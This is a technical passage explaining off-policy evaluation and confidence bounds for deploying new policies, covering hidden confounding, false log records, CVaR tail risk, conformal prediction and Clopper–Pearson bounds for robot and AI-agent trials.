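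Some companies never stored the probabilities and have to infer them from the log. Chandak and colleagues warn that estimating them can introduce bias and lead to more unsafe decisions.

### Hidden causes of past actions

The recorded probabilities can also be right on average but wrong for particular users. Thomas assumes that the old policy chose each action using only the observation recorded in the log. This is safe if software draws a random number and logs the probabilities it used, but much less safe if a doctor or salesperson could overrule the software for reasons they didn't write down.

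Suppose each user visits once. Half of the users are keen and click on 30% of the advertisements they see, and the other half click on 5%. These rates are the same for advertisements A and B, so any policy earns 0.175 clicks per user. The log lists the probability of showing B as 25% for every user, but an unrecorded rule actually shows it to 45% of keen users and 5% of the others.

In this log, users click on B 27.5% of the time and on A about 14% of the time. A new policy that shows B 75% of the time would therefore have an estimated return of 0.242, 38% more than the current policy's. With 10,000 users, the estimate would be nearly nine standard errors above the true return. The checks described above would not detect the error, because B makes up 25% of the log and the weights average 1.

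The curve can also be too low. If doctors give the stronger of two drugs to sicker patients and don't record how sick they are, a policy that uses the stronger drug more often will look worse than it is.

The best protection is to let software choose some of the actions at random, as it did for the random groups in the Adobe studies. Without such data, an analyst can still get a valid lower bound by assuming a limit on how much the recorded probabilities understate the true ones. If no action was ever more than k times as likely as recorded, and no return is negative, the analyst can divide each user's weighted return by k once for each visit. In the example, k is 1.8, which reduces the estimate from 0.242 to 0.134. With 20 visits, the divisor would be 1.8^20, or about 127,000.

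### Actions the old policy never tried

Missing actions leave the lower bounds valid if no return is negative, because they can only lower the average of the importance-weighted returns. An appendix to the 2015 conference paper by Thomas and colleagues shows that this average is

ρ(e) − Σ P(h under e) × G(h)

where the sum covers the missing trajectories, which only the new policy could produce.

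The average weighted return can exceed ρ(e) if a missing trajectory has a negative return. Suppose the old policy never prescribes drug C. The new policy prescribes it to 10% of patients, who each have a return of −10, while all other patients have a return of 1. The new policy's expected return is −0.1, but the weighted returns average 0.9 because the log contains no patients who took drug C. The lower bound will approach 0.9 as the log grows, making a harmful policy look good.

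Rescaling the returns, the first step in computing the curve, prevents this. If −10 is the lowest possible return, the analyst adds 10 to every return and subtracts 10 from the final bound. The weighted returns then average 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, which becomes −0.1 after the subtraction. In effect, this gives every missing trajectory the worst possible return, which is exactly right for drug C. For a harmless but untried drug, it would be very pessimistic, and the new policy might never pass.

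Missing actions are the easiest problem on the list to detect, since the analyst can compare the two policies' probabilities without looking at outcomes. They also make the weights average less than 1 (0.9 in this example). Missing actions can make upper bounds too low unless the analyst reverses the returns before weighting them, as Thomas recommends.

### False records

*Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) studies how much false records can distort the decisions of a program that deploys a policy when the policy's lower bound exceeds a baseline. The paper considers deliberate tampering because it is the worst case, but the analysis also covers accidents such as a failed sensor or a misread handwritten note in an intensive care unit.

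Their measure of security is a number, α. Suppose someone adds k false trajectories to the log. The test is secure with constant α if raising the baseline by α keeps the probability of accepting a policy worse than the current one below δ, whatever the false trajectories contain. A smaller α means a more robust test. (Weighted importance sampling has no exact guarantee to preserve, so for that estimator they require only that the false records make acceptance no likelier than it was with clean data and the original baseline.)

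They analyzed the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound with returns between 0 and 1. For ordinary importance sampling, the α they could prove grows with the largest possible importance weight, so it can be very large. For weighted importance sampling, α is at most slightly above 1, but this still gives no useful protection because no policy can beat a baseline by more than 1.

In experiments with a gridworld and a diabetes simulator, each log had 1,500 genuine trajectories. With weighted importance sampling, adding one false trajectory raised a worse policy's average lower bound above the baseline. With ordinary importance sampling, it took 49, or about 3% of the enlarged log. Ozisik and Thomas explain that the weighted estimate was more accurate to begin with, so a smaller increase was enough to take it past the baseline. The difference therefore doesn't show that the ordinary estimator is more robust.

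The defense, Panacea, caps the importance weights. The user chooses α and states the largest number of false trajectories the log might contain, and the program calculates the cap. In the diabetes simulation with the weighted estimator, the strictest setting raised the number of false trajectories needed from 1 to 65. The cap also lowers genuine large weights, which lowers the bound, so the company will keep its old policy more often even when the new one is better. The guarantee fails if the log contains more false trajectories than the user allowed for, and too large an α gives no protection.

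CUT already caps the weighted returns, which limits the influence of any one record. With a cap of 9 and 10,000 users, changing one record can raise the capped average by at most 0.0009. But CUT sets the cap to get a high bound rather than to resist false records, and the data it uses to set the cap may also contain false records.

### A reward that leaves something out

A curve can give valid bounds on a quantity that the company shouldn't be maximizing. Thomas quotes Norbert Wiener's 1964 warning that a machine gives you "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and knows of no general solution beyond adjusting the reward by trial and error.

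Using clicks as the reward can cause this kind of error. Thomas and colleagues counted orders instead in their 2017 study, since a click that doesn't lead to a sale has no value in itself. An analyst whose log records both can draw a curve for each with the same importance weights. If the new policy gets more clicks but fewer orders, the curve for orders may show it.

Combining everything into one reward can hide harm, because a gain in one part can offset a loss in another. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes a program that adjusts insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient. Separately from the general reward, it requires that a new dosing policy not make dangerously low blood sugar more common. The amount of data needed was still practical, since the program began to propose changes frequently after roughly 100 to 150 days of records.

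Additional curves can't show effects that appear only after the log ends. Theocharous and colleagues describe "recommendation fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to advertisements and promotional emails they see too often. If the log stops after ten visits, a policy that promotes heavily may look excellent because its users haven't tired of the promotions yet. To find out whether they do, the company would have to follow some of them for longer.

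## What if the danger is a few very bad outcomes and not a low average?

The curve describes uncertainty about a policy's average return, and that average can be high even if a few patients do terribly. So even a correct curve can lead a hospital to choose a drug that severely harms one patient in a hundred.

Suppose a hospital scores each recovery from 0 (death or permanent injury) to 1. Its current rule assigns drugs at random, giving the standard drug to half its patients and each of two new drugs to a quarter. The *steady policy* would give everyone the first new drug, and the *risky policy* would give everyone the second.

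| Patient's return | Steady policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 36% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 28% | 0% |

Both new policies have an expected return of 0.792. If patients on the standard drug average 0.70, the current rule has an expected return of 0.746, which is the baseline. For each new policy, patients who took its drug have an importance weight of 4 and all others have a weight of 0. The weighted returns have a standard deviation of 1.38 for both policies, so the two t-based curves are identical in a log where every outcome occurs as often as expected. With 10,000 patients, each policy has a 95% lower bound of 0.769, and the confidence that its expected return is at least the baseline is about 99.96%. The CUT curves are also identical for any shared cap of 3.6 or more.

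With a million patients, the 95% bound rises to 0.790 and the 99.9% bound to 0.788, so the curve is almost vertical. The plot looks more reassuring than before, even though the risky drug still ruins 1% of the people who take it and the log now contains about 2,500 ruined patients instead of 25.

### Three measures of variation between patients

*Variance* is the average squared distance between individual returns and their mean. It is 0.0063 for both policies, so it doesn't distinguish them. Small differences among many patients can produce the same variance as a catastrophe for a few, and unusually good outcomes raise variance just as unusually bad ones do.

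*Value at risk* at level α is the lowest return g such that at least a fraction α of patients get g or less. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average return of the worst fraction α. If q is the value at risk and G is a patient's return,

CVaR = q − (average of the larger of q − G and 0) / α

At the 5% level, the risky policy's q is 0.8. One patient in 100 falls short of this by 0.8, so the average shortfall is 0.008 and the CVaR is 0.8 − 0.008/0.05 = 0.64.

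| Measure | Steady policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| Value at risk, 1% | 0.70 | 0 |
| Value at risk, 5% | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| CVaR, 1% | 0.70 | 0 |
| CVaR, 5% | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| CVaR, 10% | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The 5% value at risk makes the risky policy look better because it doesn't measure how bad the worst 1% of outcomes are. CVaR does, but the risky policy still looks better at the 10% level, because nine-tenths of its worst 10% of outcomes score 0.8, while the steady policy's worst 10% all score 0.7. The steady policy ranks higher only at levels below 8%. A hospital that wants to prevent a one-in-a-hundred disaster should therefore choose a level near 1%, and choose it before comparing policies.

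### Weighting patients instead of returns

The importance-weighted returns can't be used to calculate these measures. In the hospital's log, the weighted returns are 0, 2.8, 3.2 or 3.6, although no patient can score above 1. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (Chandak, Shankar and Thomas, 2021) shows that weighting the returns corrects only their mean. In its example, the new policy always takes an action that earns 1, so its returns have zero variance. The old policy took that action half the time, so the weighted returns are 2 or 0, with a variance of 1.

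The solution is to leave the returns alone and weight the patients. The estimated share of patients who would score x or less under the new policy is

F(x) = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × (1 if patient i scored x or less, 0 if not)

In a log of 10,000, about 25 patients took the risky drug and scored 0. Each counts as 4 patients, so the estimated share is 100/10,000, or 1%. This estimate is unbiased for the same reason as the estimate of the expected return. Repeating the calculation for every x gives the whole distribution of returns, and the analyst can compute any of the measures above from it. The shares may not add up to exactly 1. They would add up to 1.04 if 2,600 patients happened to take the drug.

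Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021) developed this estimator for sequences of decisions in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*. They give two formulas for CVaR. The simpler one adds up all the returns at or below q and assumes that returns vary continuously. For the risky policy at 5%, where 99% of patients score exactly q, it would give 15.8, while the shortfall formula above gives the correct value of 0.64.

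It also matters which patients the analyst counts. Counting those who scored 0 on the risky drug estimates their share with a standard error of 0.0020. Counting those who scored more than 0 and subtracting from 1 has a standard error of 0.0173, because it includes the chance variation in how many patients took the drug. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, found large differences of this kind in simulations and suggest using whichever count varies less at each threshold. (One sentence in the paper recommends the indirect count for low rewards, but its own variance formulas favor the direct one.)

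### A band that bounds every measure at once

To get guarantees, Chandak and colleagues put a confidence band around the estimated distribution. The analyst

1. chooses a few thresholds on the scale of returns;
2. computes a lower and an upper bound on the share of patients at or below each threshold, dividing the permitted error rate δ among the thresholds; and
3. extends each upper bound to all lower thresholds and each lower bound to all higher ones, which is valid because the share can only grow as the threshold rises.

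Each share is the mean of a weighted 0-or-1 variable, so the analyst can use existing bounds on means in the second step. The true distribution then lies entirely inside the band with probability at least 1 − δ.

A lower bound on any measure is the measure's lowest value among the distributions that fit inside the band. For the expected return, value at risk and CVaR, this value comes from the band's upper edge, which puts as many patients as possible at low returns. All of these bounds hold at the same time with probability 1 − δ, because they can fail only if the true distribution lies outside the band.

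For example, suppose the hospital decided in advance to use a single threshold just below 0.7. None of the about 2,500 patients who took the steady drug scored below 0.7, so a 95% upper bound on the true share of patients below the threshold is 0.12%. In the worst distribution consistent with that bound, 0.12% of patients score 0 and the rest score 0.7. The average of the worst 1% is then 0.616, which is a 95% lower bound on the steady policy's CVaR. The same method gives 0 for the risky policy, which is correct.

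Besides the usual assumptions about the log, Chandak and colleagues require that the old policy was reasonably likely to take every action the new one would. The analyst also needs to know the lowest possible return, because the calculation assigns it to the patients about whom the log contains the least information. Long trajectories remain a problem because the method uses the same weights.

They tested 95% bounds on the mean, variance, a quantile and CVaR in a diabetes simulator, a recommendation system and a gridworld, with 30 trials of each. The bounds on the mean were competitive with those from the 2015 method, even though all four bounds had to hold at once. Bounds on variance and CVaR took more data to tighten than bounds on the median. Bootstrap bounds were much tighter but had no guarantee.

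If conditions may have changed since the log was recorded, the analyst can widen the band by the largest plausible change in any share. This loosens the bound on the median slightly but the bound on the tail much more. A change of one percentage point allows the entire worst 1% to score 0, so the CVaR bound falls to 0 whatever the log contains. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) has a similar limit when it bounds CVaR with samples from a similar distribution that requires less computation. Its bounds are informative only if the tail fraction is larger than the difference between the two distributions.

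### One error limit for the whole distribution

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, use a simpler band for problems with one decision per person. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated share is wrong by no more than

ε = 4W ln(4/δ)/n + 2√(2M ln(4/δ)/n)

at every threshold, where W is the largest possible weight and M is the average squared weight. Many measures can change by at most a constant times ε when the distribution changes by ε. With returns between 0 and D, the constant is D for the expected return, 3D² for variance and D/α for CVaR. Value at risk has no such constant. If the risky drug's share of ruined patients rose from 0.9% to 1%, its 1% value at risk would drop from 0.8 to 0.

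The method is quick because one calculation of ε covers every measure with a known constant, but its bounds are very loose in the tail. With 10,000 of the hospital's patients, ε is 0.125 at 95% confidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the margin is then 0.125 for the expected return, 2.5 for the worst 5% and 12.5 for the worst 1%. Reducing the last margin to 0.1 would take about 140 million patients. The tail margins are this large because ε has to cover the middle of the distribution, where the estimate varies most, and the method then multiplies it by 1/α. A band with separate bounds at each threshold can be much narrower at the low end.

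Huang and colleagues tested the accuracy of the estimates but did not count how often the error limits failed. On one set of classification data, converted into a log of decisions, a doubly robust estimator needed about a tenth as much data as weighting alone. On another, where the model it relied on was poor, it did worse until the log was larger. In a diabetes simulator, it estimated the average of the worst 5% more accurately than the alternatives. The 2022 paper extended the estimator to sequences of 200 decisions. It was again more accurate than weighting alone, although with very little data the model alone sometimes did best.

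Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, allow for actions that the old policy never took. They treat the outcomes of these actions as the worst possible, which adds the share of people affected to the error limit. They then choose the policy with the highest lower bound, and they prove that the loss from choosing wrongly shrinks with the size of the log as fast as it does for expected reward. From this they conclude that other risk measures carry "no additional statistical cost". That is true of the rate, but the factor 1/α remains. If the old policy never took the relevant action for 1% of patients, there is no useful bound on the worst 1%. (Their definition of CVaR averages the highest values, which are the worst outcomes for costs but the best for rewards.)

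### Bounding the variance directly

An analyst who cares only about variance can use the method of Chandak, Shankar and Thomas. Variance is the average squared return minus the square of the average return. They estimate the first part by weighting the squared returns. They estimate the second by splitting the log in half and multiplying the two halves' estimates of the expected return. Squaring a single estimate would square each person's weight, and a squared weight no longer corrects for the change of policy. The variance estimate is unbiased, but it can be negative when the log is small.

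They get an upper bound on the variance by subtracting a lower bound on the second part from an upper bound on the first. In 100 trials on each of several simulated problems, these guaranteed bounds were conservative, while bootstrap bounds were tighter but sometimes failed more often than permitted. The universal method later bounded the variance with as little as a tenth of the data, partly because it doesn't square a bound on a heavily weighted average.

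### What will happen to the next patient?

A *prediction interval* is a range that should contain a single new outcome with a stated probability. With more data, a confidence interval for the average shrinks towards a point, but a prediction interval shrinks only until it matches the variation between patients.

*Conformal prediction* computes such intervals with few assumptions about how outcomes are distributed. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (2022) adapts it to a new policy that makes one decision per person, and *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) extends it to sequences of decisions. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) describes the one-decision procedure. The analyst splits the log in two and uses one part to estimate how much more likely each outcome is under the new policy. The analyst then scores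 each record in the other part by how unusual its outcome was for that kind of patient, and uses the estimates to weight the scores. After adding an infinite score to represent the new patient, the analyst finds the lowest cutoff with at least 95% of the total weight at or below it. The interval contains every outcome whose score is no higher than this cutoff.

The basic guarantee holds only on average over patients, so the interval may be wrong more often for some kinds of patient than others. The interval can also miss rare disasters. A 95% interval for the steady policy has to run from 0.7 to 0.9. For the risky policy, the single value 0.8 is enough, because 99% of patients score exactly that. The risky policy therefore looks more predictable, and the danger appears only in intervals above 99%.

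### A second plot, for the worst outcomes

The distribution of returns is easy to confuse with a risk quantification plot. A graph of the share of patients who score more than each value also falls from 1 to 0 above an axis of returns. For the risky policy, 99% of patients score more than 0.5, so the height of this curve at 0.5 is 99%. The height of the risk quantification plot at 0.5 is practically 100%, because the average return is almost certainly higher than 0.5. A confidence band around the distribution covers every return threshold at one confidence level, while a risk quantification plot covers only the expected return, at many confidence levels.

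An analyst can combine the two ideas by plotting lower bounds on CVaR. For each error rate δ, they compute a band, find the CVaR of its upper edge, and plot that value at height 1 − δ. The vertical line should mark the current policy's CVaR instead of its average. That CVaR also comes from few patients (the worst 1% of 10,000 is only 100), so an upper bound on it would be a safer baseline.

For the hospital, with a threshold just below 0.7 and 10,000 patients, the two plots would show these bounds.

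| Confidence level | Expected return, either policy | Worst 1%, steady policy | Worst 1%, risky policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.792 | 0.681 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.780 | 0.655 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.769 | 0.616 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.760 | 0.571 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 0.749 | 0.507 | 0 |

The second plot shows a difference between two policies that look the same in the first. Its curve for the steady policy is also much less steep. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% lowers that policy's bound on the expected return by 0.02 and its bound on the worst 1% by 0.11.

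The steady policy is an easy case, because none of its patients did very badly. For the risky policy, estimating the average of the worst 5% as precisely as the expected return takes about five times as many patients, and the worst 2% about 33 times as many. Theoretical results also show that rarer tails need more data, but they differ on how much. According to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on preference learning, the effective sample size for a tail is the tail's share of the data, so the worst 1% would need about 100 times as much data as the average. Huang and colleagues (2022) prove a lower limit on the error that grows in proportion to 1/α, which for the worst 1% would mean 10,000 times as much data. Their limit applies to the hardest problems, such as those where the largest importance weights fall on the worst outcomes. An analyst can check for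 this by looking at the weights of the worst trajectories in the log.

The ordinary plot also implies a bound on the tail, but it is usually too loose to be useful. If M is the highest possible return and L is a lower bound on the expected return, the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes is at least M − (M − L)/α. For the hospital's worst 1%, this bound is above 0 only if L is within 0.009 of the maximum return of 0.9.

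A simulator that can start from any situation lets a company collect tail data more efficiently than by running the policy from beginning to end. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, use a small pilot sample to find the steps whose uncertainty affects CVaR most, then use most of the remaining sampling budget on those steps. In a gridworld with a cliff, the mean squared error was 76% lower than with complete runs of the same total length. In workflows where a language model reviewed answers to financial questions in six calls, a more cautious version of the method reduced error by a factor of 2.4 to 3.4 compared with complete runs. The method needs new samples from chosen situations, so it can't be applied to an old log.

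## Can the plot be drawn from test runs of the new policy?

Yes, the plot can be drawn from test runs, as Thomas noted when suggesting a trial on a small share of users, and the calculation is much simpler. Records from the new policy have an importance weight of 1, as they did in the last of the three 2015 curves, so the estimate can't depend mostly on a few users with large weights.

Test runs require the new policy to act before anyone has a bound on its performance. On a website this may lose some clicks, but in a hospital it may harm patients. Showing a success rate of at least 99.9% with 95% confidence takes 2,995 runs without a failure. A policy that succeeds 99% of the time would fail about 30 times in that many runs. Running the policy in a simulator avoids the harm, but the curve then describes the policy's performance in the simulator rather than in real use.

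### Sixty successes in sixty runs

Suppose a robot succeeds in all of 60 independent runs. If its true success rate is p, the probability of such a record is p⁶⁰. The lower bound at error rate δ is the value of p that makes this probability equal to δ:

L(δ) = δ^(1/60)

A policy with a true success rate below L(δ) would have had less than a δ chance of a perfect record. The curve's height at a success rate of p is therefore 1 − p⁶⁰. When some runs fail, the bound is the p at which the probability of at least the observed number of successes equals δ. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934 and is exact for any number of runs. For one failure in 60, the equation is

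p⁶⁰ + 60p⁵⁹(1 − p) = δ

| Confidence level | Lower bound, 60 of 60 | Lower bound, 59 of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.989 | 0.972 |
| 80% | 0.974 | 0.951 |
| 95% | 0.951 | 0.923 |
| 99% | 0.926 | 0.894 |
| 99.9% | 0.891 | 0.856 |

One failure lowers the observed success rate by less than 0.017, but it lowers the 99.9% bound by 0.035. At a baseline of 0.95, it reduces the confidence from 95.4% to 80.8%. The company needs 59 runs with no failures or 93 runs with one to reach 95% confidence at that baseline. It can't simply add 33 runs after seeing the failure, because that would be a second look at the data.

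The general-purpose bounds do badly here. All 60 returns are 1, so the t-based bound and the bootstrap both give a lower bound of 1 at every confidence level. CUT is still valid, but it doesn't use the fact that every return is 0 or 1. With a cap of 1 fixed in advance, it gives a lower bound of 0.854 at 95% confidence and 0.699 at 99.9%.

The betting method gives the same curve as δ^(1/60) if the gambler stakes everything on every run. An analyst who commits to that strategy beforehand may choose the confidence level after seeing the plot. But a single failure would bankrupt the gambler and leave the analyst with no curve.

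### One confidence level or the whole curve?

Recent studies of direct trials mostly report their results at one confidence level. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) tested robot policies trained to imitate human demonstrations. Roboticists often evaluate such policies with fewer than 50 runs and report only the average. In one experiment, a robot had to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. It succeeded in 38 of 50 runs with no other red object in view, and in 4 of 50 with one. The 95% lower bounds on its success rate were 0.641 and 0.035.

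The Clopper–Pearson bound for 38 successes would have given a whole curve from the same runs. The confidence that the true success rate is at least 0.60 is about 98.7%, falling to 93.4% for 0.65 and 77.7% for 0.70. At 95% confidence, the policy comfortably meets a required success rate of 0.60 but narrowly fails to meet 0.65.

Vincent and colleagues vary the confidence level when planning a test. Their software takes any two of the confidence level, the number of runs and the tightness of the bound, and computes the third. They measure tightness by how far the bound falls below the true success rate on average, taking the true rate for which this average shortfall is largest. For 50 runs at 95% confidence, the shortfall is 0.118.

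Their bound is slightly higher than Clopper–Pearson because it adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the number of successes, which makes the error rate exactly δ. For 4 successes in 50, their bound is 0.035, while Clopper–Pearson gives about 0.028. But the random number can also change the bound noticeably. After 60 successes in 60 runs, a draw of 0.5 would raise the 95% bound from 0.951 to 0.962, and any draw above 0.95 would raise it to 1. The error rate would still be correct over many tests, but a bound of 1 that depended on a random draw would be hard to defend to executives deciding whether to deploy the policy.

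A full curve would also add to the results in *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a procedure for deciding whether a company can rely on an AI agent. The agents in the trial audited medical records, answering questions such as whether a patient in intensive care developed kidney injury after a scan. Each agent stated its confidence in its answer, and answers with confidence below a threshold went to a clinician. The records were old, so the trial put no patients at risk.

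The researchers tested 16 systems. They chose each system's threshold on 375 cases, then used another 375 cases to compute a 95% lower bound on the success rate of agent and clinician together. Fifteen systems had a bound above the 76% target, though one did so only by sending every case to a clinician. The graphs vary the target over 31 values and keep the confidence level at 95%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both qualified, with lower bounds of 0.764 and 0.826. Repeating the calculation at other confidence levels gives about 97% confidence that Luna meets the target and more than 99.99% confidence that Sonnet 5 does. A hospital that required 99% confidence would therefore reject Luna, whose lower bound at that level is about 0.75.

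Such a curve would need a warning, because the study assumed that clinicians would get 90% of the cases sent to them right. Chatrath and colleagues attach no uncertainty to this figure, so the more cases a system sends to clinicians, the steeper its curve. For the system that sent every case, the estimate and the lower bound were both 0.900, so its curve would be a vertical line at 0.9, based entirely on the assumption.

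In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) checked their bounds on simulated robots at a single confidence level, 80%. They computed each bound from 100 runs and repeated the calculation 1,000 times. The bounds on average cost, the cost of the worst runs and the probability of failure were each correct at least 80% of the time. The bounds on average cost and on the mean cost of the worst runs were rather loose.

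In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) report their main results at 99% confidence and try other levels in an appendix. Their graphs resemble risk quantification plots in the same way that a distribution of patients' returns does. The vertical axis shows the share of new tasks on which the policy should reach at least a given level of performance, and every point on a main curve has the same 99% confidence.

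### When deployment differs from the test

A curve from direct trials applies only to the conditions of those trials. The ice-pouring robot succeeded in 76% of trials with no second red object in view. If a quarter of the kitchens it worked in had such an object in view, its expected success rate would be about 59%.

Vincent and Nishimura's team tests the policy in the changed conditions. It is hard to guess which changes matter. In simulation, changing the color of a can and the floor made one policy perform much worse, while changing the color of a cube hardly affected another. The researchers computed 100 bounds for each of five such tasks, using 40 runs per bound. The 95% bounds on the success rate were correct in 90 to 97 cases out of 100, about what one would expect given random variation. The team also advises fixing the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting conditions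 beforehand, and warns that even the change in light at sunset can undermine the guarantee.

This works when the company can recreate the conditions it is worried about. Usually, nobody knows exactly how a simulator differs from reality, so the 2023 simulation paper assumes a limit, α, on the difference. If the real success rate is at most α below the simulated one, the analyst can subtract α from every lower bound, which moves the whole curve left by α. After 60 successes in 60 simulated runs, an α of 0.05 would lower the 95% bound from 0.951 to 0.901.

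Ignoring the difference can make the bound too high. Suppose the policy succeeds 95% of the time in the simulator but only 90% of the time in reality. The 95% Clopper–Pearson lower bound would exceed the real success rate in about 19% of tests with 60 simulated runs, and in more than 99% of tests with 600. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that α may be hard to specify. Checking it requires some real runs, so a simulator can reduce the number of risky trials but can't eliminate them.

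Schnitzer's team considers a policy that will be used on new tasks, such as walking with a different body weight. The researchers sample tasks, run the policy many times on each, and compute a lower bound on its performance for each task. They then count how many of these bounds reach the required performance and use the count to compute a lower bound on the share of new tasks where the policy would reach that level.

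If they knew the policy's exact performance on each of 200 tasks, and it was good enough on all of them, the formula for a perfect record would apply again. The 99% lower bound on the share would be 0.01^(1/200), or 97.7%. The actual bound is lower because the bounds for individual tasks can be wrong. With the paper's settings, which allow each task's bound a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the highest possible result is about 93% for 200 tasks and 80% for 50. More runs per task make these limits easier to reach but can't raise them.

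Pooling the runs as if they were all independent would make the curve far too steep. A thousand runs on each of 200 tasks give 200,000 runs, but only 200 examples of what a new task might be like.

Schnitzer and colleagues simulated 50 to 200 tasks, with 100 to 1,000 runs per task. In every environment, their guarantees were below the success rates estimated from ten million runs, and often close to them. The theorem requires the new task to come from the same distribution as the test tasks, so it gives no guarantee if someone chooses the test tasks by hand. The researchers leave the move from simulation to reality for future work.

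Chatrath's team likewise limits its claims to the kinds of cases it tested. If the agent, its tools or the mix of patients changes, the company must rerun the agent on suitable cases. If only the assumed skill of the clinicians changes, the company can recompute the results from the existing runs.

### Old records or new runs?

The example of the website with two advertisements illustrates when a trial is worth its risks. The current policy shows advertisement B on 25% of visits. The table gives the number of old records, weighted by ordinary importance weights, needed to estimate a new policy's expected clicks as precisely as one trial user would.

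| New policy | 2 visits per user | 20 visits per user |
|---|---|---|
| Shows B on 30% of visits | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Shows B on 75% of visits | 8.4 | about 150 million |

Old records are nearly as good as new ones for the policy that resembles the current one when users visit twice, and they have already been collected. They are almost useless for the very different policy when users visit 20 times. A hundred trial users would usually be enough to show that this policy is better, since it would earn 3.5 clicks per user, compared with 2.5 for the current policy.

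Old records have a further advantage when the two policies are similar. The analyst can estimate both policies' returns from the same users, so most of the chance variation cancels in the difference. With 10,000 records of two visits each, the gain from showing B on 30% of visits instead of 25% is 0.01 clicks per user, with a standard error of 0.001. A trial that gave the two policies to separate groups would need about 460,000 users in each group to be as precise. To use this advantage, the analyst would have to plot lower bounds on the gain itself, because an ordinary risk quantification plot treats the baseline as a fixed number.

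In a trial with separate groups, the current policy's performance is uncertain too, so the analyst needs an upper bound on it, as in the forecasting method described earlier. Vincent and Nishimura's team used published results to compare two robot policies, RT-2 and VC-1, in this way and found RT-2 better in all three settings they examined.

Going by Thomas's published plot, a trial of the new policy on about 6,000 users would typically have given the same 95% lower bound as the log of 100,000 users, if clicks vary roughly as independent events would. Part of the difference comes from CUT's conservative bound, and the rest from reweighting. For an advertising policy, showing 6,000 people a possibly worse choice of advertisements seems a minor harm. For a drug-dosing policy, it would be worth using the 100,000 old records first, because they might show that the policy is too poor to try on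 anyone.
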